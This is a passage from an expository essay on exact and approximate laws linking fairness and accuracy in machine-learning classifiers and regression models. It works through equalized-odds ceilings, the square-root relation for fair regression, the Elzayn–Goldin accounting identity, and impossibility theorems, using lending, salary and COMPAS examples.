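| 5.2 (the most accurate) | 0.764 | 91.9% |
| 4.5 | 0.776 | 91.3% |
| −1.2 | 0.779 | 68.7% |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 62.5% |

Moving the cut-off slightly up or down from 4.5 makes the classifier less fair. The only rules fairer than the 4.5 cut-off approve or refuse nearly everyone, so a tiny gain in fairness lowers accuracy by more than 22 points. At this break in the curve, the product of fairness and accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.54.

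Tang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, a classifier beyond such a peak cannot be more accurate than applying either group 1's best rule or group 0's best rule to everyone, whichever is more accurate. In this example, that limit is about 91%, so the theorem accounts for only a small part of the fall.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the frontier may not be convex. This seems to contradict Menon and Williamson, but Tang and colleagues do not allow randomisation. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between the cut-off of 4.5 and approving everyone, fairness is 0.888 and accuracy is 76.9%. Mixing the two policies in other proportions gives the remaining points on the line between them, so the frontier no longer has a break.

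Using group membership helps far more. Group 0's scores have the same pattern as group 1's but are 4 points lower, so cut-offs of 6.5 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 0 satisfy equalized odds exactly, with an accuracy of 96%. A decision-maker who can use separate cut-offs avoids the sudden fall that comes with a single cut-off.

### A ceiling made of straight lines

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, proved an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier, in which the two groups may have different slopes. Let ε be the largest permitted gap in true or false positive rates, m the share of the more common label, and s_A and s_B the groups' shares of the population. Then

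accuracy ≤ m + the smaller of (1 − m)·d_B + s_A·ε and (1 − m)·d_A + s_B·ε.

Here d_A measures how well the features separate positive from negative people within group A. It is the total variation distance between their feature distributions, which equals the largest difference between the true and false positive rates that any rule can achieve in the group. d_B is defined the same way for group B.

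The proof replaces group A's rates with group B's. Because the two groups' rates can differ by at most ε, this changes the overall accuracy by at most s_A·ε, and d_B limits how accurate a classifier with group B's rates can be. The same reasoning with the groups reversed gives the other expression. When ε is zero, the group whose labels are harder to separate limits the accuracy for both groups.

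Zhong and Tandon estimated the distances on three datasets, comparing white people with everyone else:

| Dataset | Limit at ε = 0 | Limit at ε = 5 points | Limit with no fairness requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.5% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
| Law school | 72.4% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| Adult | 89.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

On COMPAS, the ceiling rises by 0.66 points per point of permitted gap until the gap reaches 3.4 points, then by 0.34 points per point until it meets the limit with no fairness requirement. The ceiling gets steeper towards greater fairness, as convexity requires of the frontier, whereas a constant-product curve would get flatter.

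This upper limit on accuracy can be well above the frontier. The neural networks in Islam and colleagues' experiments were about 69% accurate on COMPAS without a fairness requirement, compared with a limit of 80.1%. Zhong and Tandon show that, without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier reaches their limit when the two labels are equally common or everyone has the same label. It can fall short when the labels are split in other proportions.

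The estimated ceilings, on the other hand, could be lower than the true ones, because Zhong and Tandon calculated the distances with small neural networks. This method tends to give values that are too low when the networks miss part of the pattern. The three fair classifiers they trained stayed below the estimated ceilings, which is consistent with the theorem but does not show that the estimates are right.

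### Changing the scale changes the formula

The straight frontier in the example with the sudden jump is A = (1 + gap)/2. With F defined as 1 minus the gap, F × A rises from 0 to 0.5 along it. Now define fairness as

F = 1/(1 + gap).

This is also a reasonable score. It equals 1 at parity, falls as the gap grows and ranks all classifiers in the same order as before. But F × A is now exactly 0.5 everywhere on the frontier, so the product law holds. The mixing argument does not apply, because the score of a mix of two classifiers is not the weighted average of their scores.

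A similar trick works for any frontier on which accuracy falls steadily. If A = h(gap), defining F as a constant divided by h(gap) makes the product A × F constant. Rescaling accuracy also changes the formula. In this example, if A is the amount by which accuracy exceeds the constant classifier's and F is 1 minus the gap, the product is zero at both ends of the frontier and positive in between. A product law is therefore testable only if its author fixes both scales first and uses them for every dataset.

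If the scales are fixed, the two frontiers in Menon and Williamson's example refute far more than the product law. The score 1/(1 + gap) works for the population with the sudden jump, but for the one with the smooth rise, the product increases from 0.31 to 0.56. No other scale can work for both populations, because their frontiers cross at a parity gap of about 15 points, where the best accuracy is 57.5% in both.

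Suppose a formula predicts accuracy from fairness and one constant per dataset, and a single point on the frontier determines that constant. The two populations' frontiers share a point, so the formula would give both populations the same constant and the same accuracy at every other gap. But at a gap of 100 percentage points, their best accuracies are 100% and 62%. So no formula of this kind can be a general law for the frontier, however it rescales fairness and accuracy.

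### Why a hyperbola can still fit well

As an earlier example showed, the product law is hard to tell from a straight line over a short range of fairness. A straight line joining two points on the curve K/F lies above the curve between them. Halfway along the range, the gap is about (d/F)² of the accuracy on the curve, where F is the fairness at the midpoint and d is half the width of the range. This is 4% for a range from 0.6 to 0.9, but only 0.35% from 0.8 to 0.9.

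The pure product law often fails to match the steepness of the curve, but adding a constant fixes this. For example, suppose accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at F = 0.8 to 95% at F = 0.9. The hyperbola A = 0.55 + 0.36/F passes through both ends and differs from the line by only 0.15 percentage points in the middle. That is about the standard error of an accuracy estimate from 10,000 test records.

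With three constants, a hyperbola can also bend outward, as frontiers do. With F as 1 minus the parity gap, the formula

(1.508 − F)(0.6515 − A) = 0.0474

stays within about 0.4 points of the smooth frontier in Menon and Williamson's example, all the way from a gap of 100 points to parity. The true curve is not a hyperbola, and another population would need three different constants.

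## Are there exact laws linking fairness and accuracy?

Researchers have proved two exact relations between fairness and error. Both measure error by the squared difference between prediction and outcome rather than by the share of correct decisions, so they are consistent with the product law failing for classifiers. The first describes a trade-off for models that predict a number, such as a salary. The second applies to models that predict a probability, and implies that a more accurate model has less total unfairness.

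### Comparing groups when the prediction is a number

For a model that predicts salaries, which has no approval rates to compare, demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, measured departures from parity with the Wasserstein-2 distance. The calculation ranks the people in each group by their predictions and pairs those of the same rank across groups. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between paired predictions.

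| Rank | Group A | Group B | Barycentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $40,000 | $38,000 | $39,000 |
| Middle | $50,000 | $46,000 | $48,000 |
| Highest | $60,000 | $54,000 | $57,000 |

In thousands of dollars, the differences are 2, 4 and 6, so the distance is √((4 + 16 + 36)/3), or about 4.3. The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the groups' distributions. When the predictions are numbers, it is the average of the groups' predictions at each rank.

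Chzhen and Schreuder define the unfairness U of a model as the groups' average squared distance from their barycentre. Here U is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. U is zero exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity.

The most accurate predictor, f\*, predicts for each person the average outcome among people with the same features and group. The added error R of another model is the average squared difference between its predictions and those of f\*. If each group counts in proportion to its size, R is the amount by which the model's mean squared error exceeds the lowest possible.

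### The square-root relation

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) had already shown that, under exact parity, the best predictor, f₀, finds each person's rank within their own group and assigns the barycentre's value at that rank. In the table, the middle person in either group gets $48,000. Each prediction moves from its original value to the barycentre, so the added error is the average squared distance moved, which is U(f\*), the unfairness of the most accurate predictor. No other common distribution is closer, so this is the smallest increase in error that exact parity allows. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) also describes the best fair predictor as a barycentre.

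Chzhen and Schreuder asked what happens between these two ends. Suppose a company may keep at most a fraction α of the original unfairness. They proved that the best predictor is

f_α = √α · f\* + (1 − √α) · f₀.

Everyone's prediction moves the same proportion of the way towards its fair value. The added error and unfairness are then

R = (1 − √α)² · U(f\*) and U = α · U(f\*).

Taking square roots and adding them removes α:

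√R + √U = √U(f\*).

The right-hand side depends only on the population and the weights given to the groups, so the sum is constant along the frontier.

The proof treats the square roots as distances. Moving from f\* to another model shifts the groups' distributions by at most √R, and moving from that model to its barycentre shifts them by a further √U. Together, the two moves lead from f\* to a distribution that all groups share, and the shortest path to any shared distribution has length √U(f\*). So √R + √U is at least √U(f\*) for every model. The predictors f_α reach this minimum because they lie on the shortest path.

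Suppose two equally large groups have the same features, but salaries are $1,000 above the common level in one group and $1,000 below it in the other. In thousands of dollars, the offsets are +1 and −1, and U(f\*) is 1. The best fair predictor removes both offsets, and the predictor f_α multiplies each by √α.

| Share of unfairness kept | Offsets | U | R | √R + √U | R × U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
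| 100% | ±1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | ±0.87 | 0.75 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 50% | ±0.71 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 1 | 0.043 |
| 25% | ±0.50 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product of error and unfairness is not constant along the frontier, because it is zero at both ends and positive in between. But the product of fairness and accuracy is constant if fairness is F = e^(−√U) and accuracy is A = e^(−√R), which is different from the share of correct decisions. Both equal 1 at their best, and F × A = e^(−√U(f\*)) all along the frontier. Rescaling can turn any single frontier into a product law, but these same two scales work for every population that meets the theorem's conditions. The ordinary model's predictions are enough to calculate the constant before anyone trains a fair model.

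Halving the unfairness U adds only 8.6% of the error that full parity adds, and removing the other half adds the remaining 91.4%. These figures make partial fairness look slightly better than it is, because U is a squared quantity. When U halves, the salary gap in the example shrinks only from $2,000 to $1,410. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, restated the trade-off with unsquared unfairness. Keeping a fraction ε of the gap then adds (1 − ε)² of the error that full parity adds, so halving the gap adds 25% of it. They state this for the total squared error, but it holds only for the added error, since even the best predictor has some error.

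For squared error, averaging two predictors works better than choosing between them at random. In the example, averaging f\* and f₀ gives an added error of 0.25 and an unfairness of 0.25. Tossing a coin to choose between them for each person gives an added error of 0.5 and at least as much unfairness.

### What the square-root relation depends on

The theorem assumes that f\* is known, that the model may use group membership, and that predictions vary continuously within each group. The user can also choose how much each group counts. If weights are proportional to size, predictions for a 10% minority move nine tenths of the way towards those for the majority, whereas if weights are inversely proportional to size, the majority's predictions move most of the way. Weights proportional to size keep the average prediction unchanged, so a company that adjusts salaries this way does not need a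 larger budget.

The error and unfairness measures have to match. Chzhen and Schreuder proved a version for other powers q, in which R^(1/q) + U^(1/q) is constant. With absolute differences, where q is 1, the frontier is a straight line, so halving the unfairness raises R by half as much as eliminating it. Here R is the average distance from f\*, which is not the same as the increase in absolute error on the actual outcomes.

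Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, kept squared error but tried three ways of limiting the gap between groups. For two groups, they split the added error into two parts:

added error = (average squared change in the groups' weighted average) + r₁r₂ · (average squared change in the gap),

where r₁ and r₂ are the groups' shares and both averages run over all ranks. Changing the weighted average adds error without making the groups more equal, so the best predictor changes only the gap.

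How it changes the gap depends on the limit. Suppose the groups are equally large and the gap is $1,000 in the lower half of the ranks and $3,000 in the upper half:

| Measure that is halved | New gaps | Share of the full price |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | $0 and $2,000 | 20% |
| Root-mean-square gap (Wasserstein-2) | $500 and $1,500 | 25% |
| Largest gap | $1,000 and $1,500 | 22.5% |

If the gap were $2,000 at every rank, halving any of the three measures would incur 25% of the full accuracy loss. Only the Wasserstein-2 distance gives the same share in both populations. With the other two measures, the shape of the curve depends on how the gap varies between low and high earners.

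With limited data, estimation error makes the trade-off worse. Chzhen and Schreuder simulated five groups of 100 people with group offsets and an original unfairness of 2, so √R + √U should be about 1.41 on the frontier. They aimed to keep 20% of the unfairness, a target of 0.40 for U. Using α = 0.2 directly in the estimated model gave an average R of 0.74 and an average U of 0.40, but U exceeded that target in almost half of the runs. A more cautious setting gave averages of 0.87 for R and 0.31 for U. With either setting, the square roots of these averages add up to about 1.49.

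They also tried the approach on data about violent crime in 1,994 US communities. A method that shifts each group by a constant could not reach very low unfairness, presumably because the groups' distributions also differed in shape. That experiment measured accuracy by squared error and unfairness by absolute differences between groups, so it does not test the square-root relation.

### Does it extend to classifiers?

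For a yes-or-no outcome, f\* is the true probability of a positive label. The square-root relation therefore applies to probability scores if their quality is measured by squared error. It does not carry over to decisions made by applying a threshold to those scores.

Menon and Williamson's two populations, one with the sudden jump and one with the smooth rise, show why. The most accurate classifier has the same parity gap in both, but full parity lowers accuracy by 50 points with the sudden jump and only 6 with the smooth rise. The unfairness U of the scores does differ, at 0.25 for the sudden jump and 0.014 for the smooth rise. Applying a threshold to the scores discards this information because it treats probabilities of 51% and 100% alike.

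Later work has extended other parts of the theory. *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) credits Jiang and co-workers with connecting classification under demographic parity to a barycentre based on absolute differences. Hu and colleagues describe their findings as "extendable" to classification and cite work by Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen. That line of work shows how to build fair predictors rather than giving a formula for the loss of accuracy.

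Hu and colleagues' own classification results do not follow the squared relation closely. On a census task about public health insurance, they equalised scores between people earning below and above $45,000. The F1 score fell from 0.538 without a fairness requirement to 0.516 at full parity. With half the gap left, it was 0.528, which is 45% of the full loss rather than the 25% expected from the squared relation. This is weak evidence about the shape, because the reported uncertainties are about 0.003 and F1 is not the measure for which the relation holds.

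### The accounting identity

Earlier proofs showed that a model usually cannot meet several common fairness criteria at once. Building on these, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) proved in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that, for probability scores, the total of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between groups depends only on the population and the scores' accuracy.

Their one main assumption is global calibration: the scores must be calibrated for the population as a whole, but not necessarily within each group. They then define two quantities for groups A and B:

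- Miscalibration, C, compares people with the same score. At each score, it is the share of positives in group A minus the share in group B.
- Imbalance, B, compares people with the same true label. For each label, it is the average score in group A minus the average in group B.

Both are weighted sums over all scores or labels. The weight is the share of people at that score or label, multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is group A's share of those people. Differences therefore count most where many people from both groups are present.

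For a yes-or-no outcome, the identity is

C + B = MSE · d,

where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores and d is group A's share among people with a positive label minus its share among people with a negative label. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The proof uses the law of total covariance. If people are sorted into categories, the covariance of two quantities is their average covariance within the categories plus the covariance of the category averages. Let Y be the true label (1 or 0), Z the score, and G equal to 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

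1. Sort people by score. The covariance of Y and G within scores averages C. Because of calibration, the average of Y at each score is the score itself. So Cov(Y, G) = C + Cov(Z, G).
2. Sort people by true label. The covariance of Z and G within labels averages B. If v is the variance of Y, and m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of positive and negative people, the rest is v · d · (m₁ − m₀).
3. The covariance of Y and G is v · d. Combining this with the first two steps gives C + B = v · d · (1 − (m₁ − m₀)).
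4. For a calibrated score, v · (m₁ − m₀) is the variance of Z, and MSE = v − Var(Z). The right-hand side is therefore MSE · d.

In the example of the lender whose applications show only the probability that an applicant will repay (90% or 30% in group A, 70% or 10% in group B), the two groups are equally large. Group A makes up 60% of those who repay and 40% of those who default, so d is 0.2.

| Score | MSE | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
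|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true probabilities | 0.150 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 80% or 20%, ignoring the group | 0.160 | 0.050 | −0.018 | 0.032 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

In every row, the total is one fifth of the mean squared error.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a risk score cannot in general be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same average score among positive people and among negative people. This result follows from the accounting identity. If all the differences are zero, MSE · d must be zero. Then either MSE is zero and the score is always right, or d is zero and group A's share is the same among positive and negative people, which means the base rates are equal.

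Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar conclusion for yes-or-no classifiers. By the definition of precision, a group with base rate b, precision P and true positive rate R has a false positive rate of

b/(1 − b) · (1 − P)/P · R.

Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in two groups with base rates of 60% and 30%. Their false positive rates are then 30% and 8.6%. This explains how ProPublica and the defenders of COMPAS could both report correct figures. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, using a score that means the same thing in both groups leads to different treatment of people with the same outcome, depending on their group.

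The theorem only separates zero unfairness from some unfairness. Elzayn and Goldin add the amount, which shrinks in proportion to the score's squared error.

### Why a trade-off can remain

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are "complements rather than substitutes" for calibrated scores. This is true of the total, but a single measure can still get worse as accuracy improves. In the lender's table, moving from 50% for everyone to the true probabilities reduces the total from 0.050 to 0.030 but raises imbalance from 0 to 0.030, so a regulator who cares only about imbalance would see a trade-off.

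The total can also be zero for a score that is unfair by every measure in the total, because unfairness against one group cancels unfairness against the other. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a base rate of 50%, and half of each group has some feature. With the feature, 90% of group A and 60% of group B repay. Without it, 10% of group A and 40% of group B do. A score that ignores the group and is calibrated for everyone combined is 75% with the feature and 25% without it. Group A's repayment rate is 30 points higher than group B's at the first score and 30 points lower at the second, so miscalibration adds up to zero. Group A's average score is 15 points higher than group B's among repayers and 15 points lower among defaulters, so imbalance also adds up to zero.

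Elzayn and Goldin stress that the identity does not make such offsets ethically acceptable. They note that a regulator who cares about absolute differences can minimise those instead, subject to the identity. The offsets also limit what "complements" can mean, because the differences people experience may grow even as better accuracy brings the net total closer to zero.

Demographic parity is not part of the total at all. Elzayn and Goldin also derived a version for yes-or-no classifiers, which treats each decision as a score equal to the share of positives among people who received it. Miscalibration then compares the groups' precision, and their share of positives among the refused. Imbalance compares their true and false positive rates. The first lender, with 200 applicants, shows what happens when approving 31 people at random in group B closes the parity gap:

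| | Original decisions | After the extra approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 70.0% |
| Parity gap | 31 points | 0 |
| Difference in precision | 14 points | 45 points |
| Miscalibration | 0.027 | 0.075 |
| Imbalance | 0.020 | −0.013 |
| Total | 0.048 | 0.062 |

The lender meets demographic parity, but the total rises by almost a third. An approval is now a much weaker sign of repayment in group B than in group A.

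The error in this version also differs from plain accuracy. Refusing everybody is 55% accurate and approving everybody is 45% accurate, but both give every applicant the same derived score, 45%, so they have the same squared error and the same total, 0.075.

### The COMPAS experiments

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, comparing Black and white defendants and leaving race out of the models. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting with more and more features, then recalibrated the scores. Adding features reduced error, and the measured total closely followed the predicted line towards zero. The algebra guarantees this match for calibrated scores, so the experiment mainly shows that recalibrating the scores and grouping them into 20 bins introduced little error.

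The identity does not determine how the total is split between the components, so the split is more informative. Fairness methods from two widely used software libraries tended to reduce either miscalibration or imbalance while increasing the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which increased the total. Logistic regression showed the same pattern as the penalty on imbalance grew.

When the penalty covered only people who reoffended, the imbalance among those who did not reoffend reversed direction. On some of the other datasets (Adult, German Credit and a bank's marketing records), both imbalances improved together. The total is therefore a poor guide to which group or which kind of person will benefit from a particular method.

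### Outcomes with more than two values

For outcomes such as income, the total depends on whether the model's average errors are largest at the outcome levels where one group is concentrated. The link with squared error no longer holds, so a model can become more accurate while this total grows.

The impossibility theorem can fail too. In Elzayn and Goldin's example, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether the outcome is above one half. It predicts 0.75 for outcomes above one half and 0.25 for those below. Group A makes up 90% of the people above one half and 10% of those below, but within each half, group membership has no relation to the outcome. The predictions are calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction, even though the model is imperfect and the average outcome is 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in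 the other group.

Elzayn and Goldin also proved that the impossibility holds again if group A's share steadily rises or steadily falls with the outcome, and if average predictions never differ by more than the outcomes do. The example breaks the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at an outcome of one half.

Chzhen and Schreuder's measure gives a different result for the same model. The model's predictions average 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so it is far from demographic parity.

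### How the two laws compare

| | Square-root relation | Accounting identity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for each population | √R + √U | (C + B) / MSE |
| Models it covers | The best predictors; all others have a larger sum | Every globally calibrated score |
| Outcome | A number, or a yes-or-no label predicted by a probability | A yes-or-no label |
| What counts as unfair | Different predictions for the two groups | Different outcomes at the same score, or different scores for the same outcome |
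| When error falls | Unfairness rises along the frontier | The net total moves towards zero |

The lender with uncertain repayment satisfies both relations. At each rank, the true repayment probabilities differ by 0.2 between the groups (90% against 70%, and 30% against 10%), so U is 0.01. The square-root relation therefore predicts that full parity adds 0.01 to the squared error. The best fair score, which gives 80% or 20% in both groups, does raise the squared error from 0.15 to 0.16. By the accounting identity, switching to this score also raises the total of miscalibration and imbalance from 0.030 to 0.032. The lender's decisions at a threshold of one half do not change, because they already satisfied parity.

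Halfway between these two scores, applicants in group A get 85% or 25% and those in group B get 75% or 15%. These scores lie on the frontier of the square-root relation, but they are not calibrated, because 90% of the people who get 85% repay. The accounting identity therefore does not apply to them. Recalibrating them would restore the true probabilities and undo the progress towards parity.
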